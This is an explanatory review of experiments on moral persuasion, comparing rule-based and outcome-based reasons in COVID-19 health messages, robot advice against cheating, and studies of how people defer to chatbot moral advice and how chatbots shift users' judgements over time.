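| Outcome-based | "these sacrifices are nothing compared to the much worse consequences for everyone" if people carry on as usual |
| Virtue-based | "it is what a good person would do" |
| No moral reason | (nothing added) |

This is a good design because the recommendation stays the same, although the reasons are not perfectly separate. The rule-based message named the people whom staying home would protect, and protecting them is an outcome. Every post also mentioned that people can spread the virus before they have symptoms, so even readers of the post with no moral reason could easily work out the consequences themselves.

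In the American study, the rule-based message had what the researchers called modest effects on several measures, including intentions, beliefs about what other people would do, and impressions of the messenger. The outcome-based message was the least effective of those tested, though most participants had predicted it would work best. Whether the message came from a leader or an ordinary citizen made little difference.

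Those results depend on how the data are analysed. Many participants chose 7 on a scale from 1 to 7, which left no room for a message to increase their intentions. The original analysis also treated the steps on the scale as equal, although moving from "very likely" to "extremely likely" may not mean the same as moving from "unlikely" to "neutral". Claessens (2020) reanalysed the data with a model that doesn't assume equal steps and considers all four intentions together. Versions of the model that took the kind of message into account were no better at predicting answers they had not been fitted to than a version that ignored it.

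Claessens also examined two of the specific findings. He estimated an 85% probability that the rule-based message made people more willing to share the post than the message with no moral reason did, and a 63% probability that it promoted handwashing more than the virtue-based message did. Neither figure is high enough to establish an effect, but 85% is not evidence that the effect is zero. The American data are compatible with either a small advantage for rule-based reasons or no advantage.

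The replication was more than three times as large, with 1,122 people in Spain, 1,107 in Chile and 1,433 in Colombia. The rule-based, outcome-based and plain messages did not differ significantly on any of the four intentions. The virtue-based message did worse than all three on every intention. The kind of message explained 1.7% of the variation in intentions to wash hands, 1.6% for sharing the post, 0.8% for staying home and 0.7% for avoiding gatherings. The pattern did not vary significantly between the countries.

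The researchers would probably have detected any sizeable difference between rules and outcomes. About 900 people read each message, which gave the researchers roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.16 standard deviations after correcting for multiple comparisons, but they could have missed a smaller one. The participants were also volunteers who came across the survey on WhatsApp and other social networks, and on average they were already very worried about the virus.

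Giving a virtue-based reason made the advice less acceptable than giving no reason, which shows that the kind of reason can matter even when the recommendation doesn't change. Perhaps some readers resented the implication that anyone who goes out is a bad person, though Frias-Navarro and colleagues didn't test this. In the American study, the virtue-based message didn't have this negative effect, and it had a modest effect on people's sense of personal responsibility for stopping the spread.

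### An apparent advantage for duty in Germany

A German experiment seems to support rule-based reasons more clearly. Bos, Drupp and colleagues (2020), in *Moral Suasion and the Private Provision of Public Goods*, surveyed 3,616 people in late March 2020. One group read an appeal by a doctor treating COVID-19 patients, which stressed the duty not to harm others. Another read an appeal by the same doctor about how distancing and handwashing affect other people's health. A third group read no appeal.

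People who read the rule-based appeal planned to have fewer contacts (p = .043) and to wash their hands more (p = .003) than people who read nothing. The outcome-based appeal had no significant effect on planned contacts (p = .348) and a weaker effect on handwashing (p = .069). Both appeals increased support for government regulation by about a tenth of a standard deviation. Bos and colleagues concluded that the rule-based appeal to duty has a stronger effect overall, and that only this appeal can get people to plan something as demanding as seeing less of each other.

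The figures don't establish that the two appeals differ. The rule-based appeal lowered planned contacts by 0.30 points on a 15-point scale and the outcome-based appeal lowered them by 0.14, each with a standard error of about 0.15. The groups were about the same size, so the 0.16-point difference between the appeals should also have a standard error of about 0.15, and could easily arise by chance. The same is true of handwashing, where the estimates were 0.41 and 0.25. One appeal's effect can be statistically significant while the other's is not, even if the two are equally effective.

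The effects may also be smaller than they sound. Bos and colleagues describe the 0.30 points as a 30.3% reduction in contacts. But on their scale, one point is the difference between halving one's contacts and cutting them by a third, so 0.30 points is probably closer to an 8% reduction.

Bos and colleagues suggest that arguing from consequences can make people think about consequences, including what they would have to give up to follow the advice. That would do little harm to advice about handwashing, which takes little effort, but could weaken advice to stop seeing friends. People might also reason that their own contribution to the outcome is tiny. If this explanation is right, outcome-based reasons should be least persuasive when a chatbot recommends something difficult, such as confessing to an affair or giving up a job. Bos and colleagues also suggest that Germans may be unusually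 receptive to arguments from duty because of the influence of Immanuel Kant, the philosopher most closely associated with rule-based ethics, but they had no second country for comparison.

### Reasons compared with reminders

Because the German control group read nothing, the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the moral argument and how much from being reminded about the virus. *Using Short Messages to Encourage COVID-19 Prevention Behaviors* (Pink, Stagnaro and colleagues, 2021) separated the two. The researchers asked 1,596 Americans to rate the persuasiveness of 56 short messages, some based on research and others written by members of the public. They then tested the four top-rated messages in three experiments with 3,719 people.

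The four messages urged people to repay the sacrifices of health care workers, protect the old and vulnerable, think of a particular young patient on a ventilator, or keep hospitals from being overwhelmed. The first resembles a rule-based reason because it appeals to a debt. The last is clearly outcome-based and ends with the claim that acting now will save lives.

The first of these experiments included only people who were not already following the guidance closely. It compared the messages with no message and with a standard notice about how the virus spreads. The standard notice and three of the four persuasive messages increased people's intentions compared with no message. None of the four did significantly better than the standard notice in this experiment, or consistently better across all three experiments.

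The message about health care workers had received the highest ratings for persuasiveness, but it had the smallest estimated effect of the four. The American participants who expected the outcome-based message to work best were also wrong, so in both cases people's opinions poorly predicted which message would persuade. A company that asked users which style of moral advice they found most convincing could be misled in the same way.

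In *Persuasive Messages for Improving Adherence to COVID-19 Prevention Behaviors*, Mourali, Benham and colleagues (2023) made a similar comparison a year into the pandemic. They asked 3,668 Canadians about their intentions, showed each person one of six flyers, and asked again. All the flyers recommended the same four precautions. One was a plain reminder, and each of the others added an appeal to duty, empathy, reciprocity, an identifiable victim, or the hope that the pandemic would soon be over.

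Intentions rose by 2.1 points out of 100 after the plain reminder and by 2.6 points after the rule-based flyer, which is not a significant difference (p = .19). However, the plain reminder also gave a reason. It ended with "These actions prevent the spread of COVID-19", while the rule-based flyer had a sentence about duty instead. So the experiment partly compares a rule-based reason with a brief outcome-based one.

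Only the empathy flyer beat the reminder overall, with a rise of 3.2 points (p = .003). It read "If we don't take the right actions, we risk the lives of others", which is an emotional argument from outcomes. Its lead over the rule-based flyer was only about 0.6 points, too small to show that it was better.

As in the American study, many people had little room to improve, since the average participant started at about 87 out of 100. Among the roughly 30% who started at 85.5 or below, the appeal to duty did increase intentions more than the reminder. But the appeals to empathy, reciprocity and an identifiable victim also helped people with lower initial intentions. People who are not yet convinced seem to be able to respond to any of several reasons.

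### Rules and outcomes when money is at stake

These health experiments all measured what people said they would do. *Do the Right Thing* (Dal Bó and Dal Bó, 2014) measured what people did with money in a voluntary contribution game. Each player in such a game decides how much to put into a common fund. The group does best if everyone contributes, but each player does better by keeping their own money and sharing in what the others put in.

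Some players read a message based on the golden rule, which tells people to treat others as they would like to be treated. Others read a message based on utilitarian philosophy. Both messages temporarily increased contributions, compared with no message and with a message that advised people to contribute but gave no moral reason.

This is some of the best evidence that a moral reason can affect behaviour when the advice stays the same, because some players received the advice without a reason. It doesn't favour either kind of reason. A moral reason may matter more here than in the health experiments because the players had probably never thought about the game, whereas by late March 2020 most people had heard many reasons to stay home. The effect also faded, which experiments that measure acceptance only once, right after the advice, can't detect.

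In Cheung's donation experiment, by contrast, neither a chatbot's advice nor a person's changed what people did with real money, but the experiment didn't vary the kind of reason given.

### Robots that advise people not to cheat

Experiments with robots bear more directly on AI advice. Boyoung Kim, Ruchen Wen and their colleagues have tested whether a robot can talk people out of cheating, and whether the ethical tradition behind its advice matters. In one experiment, 663 people rolled a virtual die and reported the first number they threw. They received 10 cents for reporting a 1, rising by 20 cents per number to 90 cents for a 5, and nothing for a 6. The more a player claimed, the less the next player could earn. The researchers recorded the actual throws, so they knew who had lied to get a larger payment.

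Before playing, participants watched a video in which either a small humanoid robot or a person gave advice or did not. There were three versions of the advice:

- Rule: "Cheating to maximize your bonus is morally wrong behavior."
- Identity: "Cheating to maximize your bonus will make you a cheater."
- Role: "A good MTurk community member would not cheat" for a bigger payment when fellow workers would lose out. (MTurk is the online marketplace where the participants had signed up for the study.)

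The identity version comes from virtue ethics, and the role version from Confucian ethics, which stresses the responsibilities that come with a person's place in a community. None of the robot's advice significantly reduced cheating. When a person gave the advice, the role version cut the odds of cheating by about 60% compared with no advice. That result was only just significant (p = .047) and was one of three such comparisons, so it could well be due to chance. Rule-based advice, which simply said that cheating was wrong, had no reliable effect when it came from a person either, so its failure when it came from the robot may have little to do with the robot.

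Kim, Wen and colleagues (2021) found that a robot's advice did not discourage cheating overall, but saw preliminary signs that advice appealing to rules worked better than advice appealing to identity or role. Three further studies by Kim, Wen and colleagues (2024) did not confirm this, as none of the three kinds of advice deterred cheating. Introducing the robot as having moral capacities made no difference.

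In the 2024 studies, people who credited the robot with more moral capacity were also more likely to cheat. Kim and colleagues attribute this to reactance, the urge to resist when someone seems to be limiting one's freedom. A robot that seems able to judge people may come across as bossier than one that seems to be reciting a script. But this is a correlation, and people who see a robot as a moral being may differ in some other way from people who don't.

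Wen, Kim and colleagues (2023) compared advice based on general norms with advice based on social roles in four experiments with 316 people. They found that a robot's role-based language may work better when people have a chance to reflect on ethical principles. The experiments averaged about 80 people each, so this finding is only suggestive. It raises the possibility that a single sentence of advice before a game leaves too little time for any kind of reason to have an effect.

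These robots never gave a purely outcome-based reason, such as "if you cheat, the next player will earn less". The role version came closest, because it mentioned the expense to other workers. The experiments therefore can't show whether rule-based or outcome-based reasons are better at preventing dishonesty. They show that a short piece of moral advice may achieve little when people can make money by ignoring it.

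### What the combined evidence on moral appeals shows

Two 2026 meta-analyses of experiments on moral appeals put these results in context. *Forced to face the truth* (Frohly, Galbiati and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 400 studies and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. If the outcome follows a bell curve, a typical person who receives a moral reminder behaves better than about 59% of those who don't, where 50% would mean no effect. The reminder had a significant negative effect in 12% of the studies, compared with the roughly 2.5% expected by chance if moral reminders never made any difference.

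Frohly and colleagues also compared different kinds of reminder. Reminders that gave information about consequences were particularly effective, while those about injunctive norms (what people ought to do) were more likely to backfire. At first sight, this is the reverse of what Everett, Colombatto and colleagues concluded from their American data.

The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because the meta-analysis compares sets of studies that differ in much more than the kind of reason. For example, researchers might choose information about consequences when people don't know the facts, and reminders of what is right when people know the facts but ignore them. Information about consequences may also work because it is new. The outcome-based message about staying home contained almost nothing people didn't already know, while a chatbot's forecast about a particular friendship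 could give the person asking new information.

The other meta-analysis, by Xu, Mulder and colleagues, covers messages that invoke moral obligations. It found a small positive effect on behaviour, according to the University of Groningen's *Moral appeals have a behavioral impact* (2026). Appeals worked better when they mentioned what most other people do, or stressed that not complying is wrong rather than that complying is good. Pushy language made them less effective. Xu and colleagues found no condition in which the effect was negative. This is consistent with backfiring in 12% of individual studies, because a kind of appeal can help on average and still backfire in some cases.

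The finding about pushy language makes it harder to compare rule-based and outcome-based reasons, because rule-based reasons tend to be more assertive. In the replication in Spain, Chile and Colombia, both messages ended in capital letters, the rule-based one with a statement that protecting others was the reader's duty and responsibility, and the outcome-based one with an instruction to think about the consequences. A rule-based reason could lose support because of its tone even if people found it convincing. An experimenter could check this by testing a gentle and a forceful version of each kind of reason.

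### Fitting the reason to the listener

Perhaps no kind of reason works best on average because different people respond to different kinds. Moral reframing applies this idea by arguing for a position in terms of values the listener already holds. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer developed it in research on American politics, where they found that conservatives became more favourable to environmental protection after reading an argument about the purity of nature rather than the usual one about preventing harm. Pink and colleagues, including Willer, list climate change, universal healthcare and military spending among the issues on which moral appeals can change people's minds.

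Reframing keeps the recommendation the same and changes the reason for it, but it usually changes which value the reason appeals to, not whether the reason is a rule or an outcome. "We have a duty to keep nature pure" states a rule and "pollution will leave our children's water filthy" predicts an outcome, yet both appeal to purity. So if reframing worked, it would show that reasons matter, but not whether rules or outcomes are more persuasive.

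Moral reframing can also fail. *Putting morality to work*, a University of Delaware dissertation, tested reframed messages about COVID-19 boosters and safe sex education on conservative Christians. It reports that these messages may in some cases have made people angrier and more inclined to argue back. One possible reason is that the messages appealed to values conservatives are thought to hold, which may not be the reasons a particular person objects.

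Moral framing can also put off people who already agree with a cause. *Liberals hesitate to share progressive causes framed with conservative moral language* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which liberals were less willing to share a message on social media for a cause they supported when it appealed to values associated with conservatives. Conservatives shared messages for causes they supported regardless of the moral language. Because sharing is public, the liberals may have worried about how they would look, and might have accepted the same argument in a private conversation with a chatbot.

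An AI model could in principle avoid some of these problems by learning what a particular user cares about. The experiment by Park and colleagues comes closest to testing this. One of their dilemmas was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home and prepare for a work presentation. For a participant who valued caring for others above achievement, two of the AI advisers recommended the party. One said that going would show the friend that she matters, and the other that it would show competence and strengthen the participant's reputation.

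The 95% confidence interval for the 1.9-point gap between these two advisers runs from −3.7 to +7.2 percentage points, so a large preference for matching reasons is unlikely. Readers could tell the reasons apart. Before the experiment, Park and colleagues kept only replies whose intended value other people identified correctly at least 85% of the time. When participants later chose an adviser to consult about new problems, the gap was 7.7 points in favour of matching reasons, but this could be chance (p = .11).

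Feinberg and Willer designed reframing to overcome resistance, but there was little here because both advisers recommended what the participant's values already favoured. The third adviser fits better, because they used the participant's own values to argue for the opposite option. In the party example, this adviser said that caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself, so it was fine to stay home. People chose this adviser most often, 40% of the time. Without a fourth adviser for comparison, though, the experiment can't show whether the matching reason was responsible.

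No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have had a language model give everyone the same verdict but give some people a rule-based reason and others an outcome-based one. Based on research on human speakers, a rule-based reason would probably make a chatbot seem more committed to its advice, if users think a chatbot can be committed to anything. The kind of reason would probably make little difference to what users say they will do, since the health experiments found no reliable difference between the two. There is much less evidence about what users would actually do. Of the experiments described here, only Dal Bó and Dal Bó's contribution game measured behaviour after both kinds of reason, and both raised contributions for a while.

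## Do users respond to the reasons, or only to the recommendation?

People may barely use the reasons in moral advice, which would explain why rule-based and outcome-based appeals differ so little in their effects. A user who asks whether to be honest with a friend about her project may react to "tell her the truth" and skim the rest. Researchers have tested this by removing the reasons from moral advice, or replacing them with terrible ones, and checking whether the advice still influences people.

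### Advice with the argument deleted

In their footbridge experiment, Krügel and colleagues tested advice for and against pushing, with and without an argument, and attributed it either to ChatGPT or to a moral advisor. Each participant saw one of the eight combinations. These are the shares who approved of pushing when the advice came from ChatGPT:

| | Advice to push | Advice not to push | Gap |
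|---|---|---|---|
| With an argument | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| Without an argument | 77% | 23% | 54 points |

Deleting the argument did not weaken ChatGPT's advice. The gap was 11 points wider without it, but with about 160 people per group, the margin of error is roughly 14 points, so the difference could be chance. Given that margin, the arguments added at most about 3 points to ChatGPT's influence. Arguments didn't make the moral advisor more influential either, so the result is probably not specific to how people respond to chatbots.

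These results fit Krügel and colleagues' view that people take advice because it offers a way out of a dilemma, and then find reasons to justify the decision. If so, people may call an argument plausible because they have already accepted its conclusion, and asking them whether the reasons convinced them would reveal little. The journal version, *Justification optional* (2026), is more cautious than the preprint and suggests only that advice "might offer users an easy way to escape".

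ChatGPT wrote both answers within weeks of its release in late 2022, and current models can write longer arguments that address the details of a user's situation. An argument also adds little in the footbridge case, because readers can think of the obvious reasons themselves.

### Good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) asked whether people who change their minds after AI advice do so because the reasons convince them or because they defer. The researchers used everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to their uncle for $200 and then finds they could get $300 online.

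Moral deference means adopting a moral view because an adviser holds it, without seeing the reasons for it oneself. A woman who decides that eating meat is wrong only because her priest says so is deferring. She isn't deferring if the priest describes how farms treat animals and she then reaches that conclusion herself. Many philosophers object to moral deference, but these experiments concern only whether it happens.

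In the first study, 189 people in the United Kingdom read six dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some participants got selfish advice and others got altruistic advice, and the researchers attributed the advice either to ChatGPT or to a philosopher called Frederick Shields. Participants marked their judgement on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the altruistic one. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read altruistic advice.

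The label made no significant difference to this effect, but the estimate of that difference has a margin of error of about 11 points, nearly as large as the effect itself. Landes and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they describe the two sources as equally persuasive.

The second study tested whether an AI's track record matters. The researchers told 490 people they were helping test a system called AdviceAI, which was really GPT-4o with hidden instructions. Participants judged a dilemma and then asked AdviceAI for advice on problems of their own choosing. Some got useful answers, while others got nonsense, such as advice to deal with lazy teammates through daily interpretive dance and potted plants. Everyone then read sensible advice about the original dilemma and judged the dilemma again.

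Participants who had seen AdviceAI's nonsense rated its advice at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50, while those who had seen a good track record rated it at 38. These opinions hardly changed how much the advice influenced their moral judgements. Selfish and altruistic advice pushed people's answers 24 points apart after a good track record and 29 points apart after a bad one, a difference that could be chance. One sensible answer raised the nonsense group's average rating to about zero.

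So people were not following AdviceAI because they thought well of its record. Either the reasons in the final advice convinced them, or they were willing to go along with any advice that looked reasonable. The third study, with 663 people, tried to separate these possibilities. AdviceAI was helpful to everyone in the earlier exchanges, and at the end it always recommended the selfish option. For the laptop dilemma, the three versions of the advice were:

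| Version | What came with the recommendation to sell for $300 | Average change in judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Good reasons | The extra money would be useful, and the uncle will probably understand | about 10 points more selfish |
| No reasons | A neutral summary of the dilemma, of similar length | 7 points more selfish |
| Absurd reasons | Laptops become sentient and may resent a low price, and fortune-telling squirrels approve | 7 points less selfish |

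Good reasons did not persuade people significantly more than a summary of the dilemma did. Absurd reasons moved people towards the option that AdviceAI had advised against. Landes and colleagues had not predicted this effect when they registered the study, so they treat it with caution.

The 10-point figure comes from the reported averages for the first two groups combined and for the second group alone. By the same arithmetic, the 3-point difference between good reasons and no reasons has a margin of error of about 4 points. Good reasons may therefore have added nothing, or as much as 7 points, which would double the effect of the bare recommendation.

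Landes and colleagues conclude that people use a rule of thumb of going along with advice if it seems good enough. They compare this to how people check AI-written code or routine emails for obvious errors without working out whether they are right. On this account, bad reasons can lead people to reject a recommendation, but good reasons do little to make them more likely to accept it.

Participants in the third study may have changed their minds because they inferred the reason for the recommendation, not because they deferred to it. The summary of the dilemma mentioned both prices, so a reader who saw the recommendation to take the higher one could tell that the reason was an extra $100. To rule this out, researchers would need recommendations whose reasons aren't obvious. For example, a chatbot could tell someone to be honest about the friend's project but to wait until next month, without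 explaining the delay. A user who agreed without knowing why would clearly be deferring.

"Deference" is also a slightly odd word for what happened in the second study, because people normally defer to someone they consider reliable, as when they believe a physicist about the states of matter. These participants were swayed just as much by an AI that had recommended interpretive dance. Landes and colleagues suggest that people decide whether to defer to each piece of advice separately, without giving much weight to its source.

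### Following advisers one doesn't trust

In the same studies, the adviser that people trusted more did not clearly influence them more. In the first, participants rated the philosopher more reliable than ChatGPT (57.6 versus 51.1 out of 100), but there was no detectable difference in how far the two swayed them. In the second, participants said they would be more willing to follow the AdviceAI that had given useful answers, but its record had made no clear difference to how much they had just changed their own judgement.

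People were also swayed by poorly rated advice. Participants in the first study rated the selfish advice 39 out of 100 for quality and the altruistic advice 79. Yet in the second study, the same kind of selfish advice changed people's answers by an average of 22 points, compared with 15 for altruistic advice. Selfish advice may have had the larger effect partly because most people started nearer the altruistic end of the scale, which left more room to move toward the selfish end.

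Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, found a similar gap in Japan, with 56 people aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83. Participants judged the switch and footbridge cases, watched a video of ChatGPT writing an argument against whatever they had answered, and judged again. Of the participants, 32% reversed their judgement in the switch case and 37% in the footbridge case. Neither general trust in AI nor previous use of chatbots predicted who would reverse. People were more likely to reverse if they had found the judgement difficult and, in the switch case, if they had been less confident about it.

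This fits the idea that advice offers a way out, because the people who found the choice hardest had the most reason to want one. But people who are unsure may also be more open to a good argument, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations because everyone received arguments. Some people might also have changed their answers because they were asked twice. The experimenter reminded each person of their first answer before showing the objection, which may have pressured them to reconsider.

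Older people shifted further than younger ones in the switch case. In the footbridge case, the older people who reversed had lower scores on nearly all the cognitive tests than those who didn't. Tamura and colleagues suggest that they may have relied on ChatGPT to save mental effort. But only 9 of the 74 older participants had used a chatbot before, so its novelty may also have influenced them. In a University of Regensburg dissertation, Wolff likewise concluded from four studies that people readily use AI advice to save effort, and found no meaningful difference in influence between AI and human advisers.

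People also seem to be poor judges of whether advice has influenced them. In a 2023 experiment by Krügel's team, 80% of participants said the statement they read had not affected their answer, according to Scimex's *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?*. But the answers they said they would have given without the statement still tended to agree with it.

Participants in the third study by Landes and colleagues also gave misleading accounts of what had influenced them. Those who read good reasons were more likely than those who read none to say that the reasons had made them rethink, but their answers hadn't moved significantly further. Participants also tended to deny that the AI's recommendation was itself a reason to change their answer. A company that surveyed its users could therefore overestimate the influence of its chatbot's reasons and underestimate the influence of its recommendations.

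### Empty explanations

Psychologists were studying whether a reason can work without anyone weighing it long before AI gave advice. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, had experimenters approach 120 people at a university copying machine and ask to go first. Some experimenters gave no reason, some said "because I'm in a rush", and some said "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a copying machine. The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more. These are the shares who agreed:

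| | Small favour | Large favour |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | 60% | 24% |
| Empty reason | 93% | 24% |
| Real reason | 94% | 42% |

Langer and colleagues concluded that people follow a script when a favour is small and accept any reason for it, even an empty one, but that they consider the reason when the favour is more demanding. Researchers call an empty reason "placebic", by analogy with a placebo.

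The groups in this famous experiment were tiny, so the jump from 60% to 93% is the difference between 9 and 14 people out of 15. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984) reports two further copier studies, with 42 and 96 people, that did not replicate the result. In another study in the paper, people agreed less often when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than when the experimenter claimed to feel really sick, so they were clearly listening to the reason.

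Tests of empty explanations from AI have also had mixed results. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), 189 people practised choosing the best age to claim Social Security, the US state pension. After each attempt, an on-screen AI assistant gave one group a useful explanation, another an explanation that contained nothing new, and a third no explanation. In a later test without help, people who had seen useful explanations made smaller errors than those who had seen empty ones, who did no better than those who had seen none. Yet participants rated the useful and empty explanations as equally satisfying.

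Shymanski and colleagues also review earlier experiments, which had mixed results. Eiband and colleagues found that an empty explanation raised trust in a system recommending healthy choices as much as a real explanation did. Nourani and colleagues tested an image classifier and found that meaningful and meaningless explanations affected users' confidence differently. Liu found that empty explanations increased trust when people thought a human had given them, but not when they thought a machine had.

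*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models standing in for human readers became more confident when energy forecasts came with a written explanation, whatever the explanation said. Because the readers were simulated, this is weak evidence about human users.

If Langer and colleagues were right that people consider the reason for a request once the favour is large, experiments with invented dilemmas may underestimate how much reasons matter. Participants lose nothing by agreeing that a stranger should sell a laptop to the highest bidder. Someone deciding whether to confess an affair has far more to lose and might examine a chatbot's reasons more closely. But the evidence for this is thin. Even in the original copier experiment, the advantage of giving a real reason when asking a large favour fell just short of statistical significance.

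### An experiment in which reasons made a large difference

In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (June 2026), Venerina, Koch and colleagues reported a result that seems to contradict those of Krügel and Landes. They adapted Solomon Asch's classic conformity experiments, in which people hear others give wrong answers before giving their own. In Russia, 165 participants answered 18 dilemmas similar to the trolley cases. For 12 of these, everyone except the control group first heard an answer that most people consider wrong.

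Some heard it from actors posing as fellow participants on a video call. Others heard it from a supposed AI, which was really recordings in a robotic voice. For another group, the AI added one or two sentences of justification.

People conformed more when the AI gave reasons. On the researchers' index, where a lower score means more conformity, the average was 1.23 with reasons and 1.56 without them, a difference of 0.8 standard deviations. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone (p = .001), but with only 41 or 42 people in each group, its true size could be anywhere from about 0.35 to 1.25 standard deviations. The group that heard human actors averaged 1.12, which was not significantly different from the group that heard the AI's reasons.

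The results may differ because Venerina's participants heard one strange answer after another. Someone might let a single unexplained answer pass but conclude after a dozen that the machine is faulty. In interviews afterwards, people who had heard no reasons called the AI "a soulless machine" or said that its developers hadn't finished training it. People who had heard reasons described it as rational and well informed about ethics. If reasons matter mostly when a recommendation looks wrong, this result fits the "good enough" account fairly well, but not perfectly. ChatGPT's advice to push the stranger also goes against what most people think, yet 77% of those who read it without an argument approved of pushing.

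The AI that gave reasons also talked more. Landes and colleagues padded their unreasoned advice to a similar length, but Venerina and colleagues had no group that heard filler instead of reasons. In that study, perhaps any extra sentences would have made the AI seem more capable, as with the empty explanations.

The experiment also cannot show which kind of reason worked. In one published example, the AI says that an option "preserves more lives". In another, it appeals to the principle of double effect, which distinguishes between intending a harm and merely foreseeing it. Venerina and colleagues describe the scripted answers as deontological, but later suggest that the AI's reasons moved people towards utilitarian decisions.

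### What this means for rules and outcomes

If people mainly check that nothing in the advice looks wrong, rule-based and outcome-based reasons should usually work about equally well. "You owe her honesty" and "she will waste another year" would both pass that check. This could explain why health messages with the two kinds of reason had such similar effects.

The counterargument experiment gives this idea some indirect support. In the switch case, most of Tamura's participants had approved of the sacrifice, so they read an argument against it, often a rule-based one. In the footbridge case, most had disapproved, so they read an argument in favour. The shares who reversed their judgment were similar, at 32% and 37%. But the dilemma and the verdict changed along with the argument, so the comparison can't isolate the argument's effect.

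On the "good enough" account, the kind of reason should matter when one kind puts people off. *The Moral Turing Test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2024) offers a possible example. Its 230 participants rated answers by humans and by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models. They tended to disagree with justifications that contained words such as "lives", "save" and "deaths", and to agree with those that contained "murder". Neither the length of a justification nor the number of typing errors clearly affected agreement.

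Answers based on saving lives usually also recommend the sacrifice, so this apparent resistance to outcome-based reasons may have been a rejection of the recommendation. The researchers asked separately whether participants agreed with the judgement and with its justification, which could have helped to show which one they were rejecting, but then averaged the two responses.

Users may also find it easier to fault outcome-based reasons, because these make predictions. The absurd reasons in the laptop dilemma were mostly forecasts, including one that the seller's phone might start printing money. Even the sensible advice included a prediction that the uncle would probably understand, which users with easily offended relatives have reason to doubt. A rule-based reason avoids this risk, though a user might reject it for sounding preachy.

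Landes and colleagues did not compare these possibilities. Their selfish advice relied on outcomes, while their altruistic advice relied on both the value of keeping a promise and the satisfaction that the uncle's gratitude would bring.

The way an AI expresses a reason can matter as well. In *Do Expressions Change Decisions?*, Okoso, Yang and Baba (2025) gave participants AI-written arguments for one side of controversial questions, such as whether children should have homework. The tone of the argument affected participants' opinions, so the forceful wording of many rule-based reasons could also affect whether people accept an AI's moral advice.

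People may also notice reasons more when they can compare them. In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024), participants tended to trust a language model's responses regardless of the type of explanation. When they could compare several responses, they trusted those with explanations more and rated false ones lower. Chatbot users usually see one answer at a time, so an experiment that shows people a rule-based and an outcome-based answer side by side might find a clear preference that has little effect on whether they accept either answer on its own.

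## Can an AI that favours one kind of moral reason change how its users judge?

People in 12 countries moved their judgements towards an AI's advice even though they generally trusted humans more. A chatbot that someone uses every day could also change how they later judge on their own, because they may hear the same kind of moral reason from it repeatedly. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*. They built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-4o, one that reasoned from moral rules and one that reasoned from outcomes, and had people discuss 20 dilemmas with one or the other.

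The two groups came to judge the dilemmas quite differently, and much of the difference remained two weeks later. Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalised the chatbots' arguments. There is good evidence that the chatbots influenced people, but much weaker evidence that they did so through their arguments, partly because of how the researchers measured moral judgement.

### Measuring two inclinations separately

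Someone who refuses to kill one person to save five might care a great deal about the rule against killing, or might care very little about the five. A single refusal can't show which. *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making* (Conway and Gawronski, 2013) applied a method called process dissociation to moral dilemmas, using pairs of cases to try to separate these two possibilities.

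*Deontological Dilemma Response Tendencies and Sensorimotor Representations of Harm to Others* describes two versions of the crying-baby case. Smothering the baby saves the townspeople from murder in the first version, but only from forced labour in the second. A rule against killing forbids smothering the baby in both, while someone who judges only by outcomes should accept it in the first and reject it in the second.

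Let C be the share of harmful acts a person rejects when the harm gives the worse result, and I the share they reject when it gives the better result. The method assumes that outcomes decide the person's answer with probability U. When outcomes don't decide it, the rule against harm does so with probability D. If neither decides it, the person accepts the harm. This gives two equations:

C = U + (1 − U) × D

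I = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives U = C − I, and rearranging the second gives D = I / (1 − U). For example, someone who rejects 90% of the harms that make things worse and 60% of those that make things better has U = 0.30 and D = 0.60 / 0.70, or about 0.86.

The formula can't score someone who always chooses the better result, because U is then 1 and D is zero divided by zero. Lyu and colleagues had to exclude one such person from their first study and four from their second.

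Both scores are calculated only from people's verdicts, not their reasons. A high D means someone tends to reject harm whatever the result. They might believe in a duty not to kill, find the act disgusting or, as Lyu and colleagues acknowledge, doubt that it would save anyone.

### Twenty dilemmas with one chatbot

In the first study, 124 people judged ten pairs of dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with their assigned chatbot, usually for two or three exchanges, and then judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 once more without the chatbot. These are their average scores:

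| | Before | Just after the talks | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule chatbot: D | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Rule chatbot: U | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Outcome chatbot: D | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Outcome chatbot: U | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

The scores must be standardised, because D can't otherwise be negative. A score of 0 is therefore about average, and a score of 1 is about one standard deviation above average. Straight after the talks, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in D and 0.98 in U. Two weeks later, they differed by 0.53 in D and 0.73 in U.

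These differences are large. The unstandardised U score had a standard deviation of 0.28 in the sample from *No Detectable Effects of Chronic Stress on Moral Decision-Making Are Found*. If U varied about as much among Lyu's participants, the initial gap in U would mean that people who had talked to the outcome chatbot accepted harm in two or three more of the ten dilemmas where harm gives the better result.

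Lyu and colleagues also suggest that the rule chatbot's effect faded while the outcome chatbot's remained stable. But D fell by 0.23 in the rule chatbot's group (p = .017) and U fell by 0.16 in the outcome chatbot's group (p = .116). These declines are too similar to show that one effect faded more than the other.

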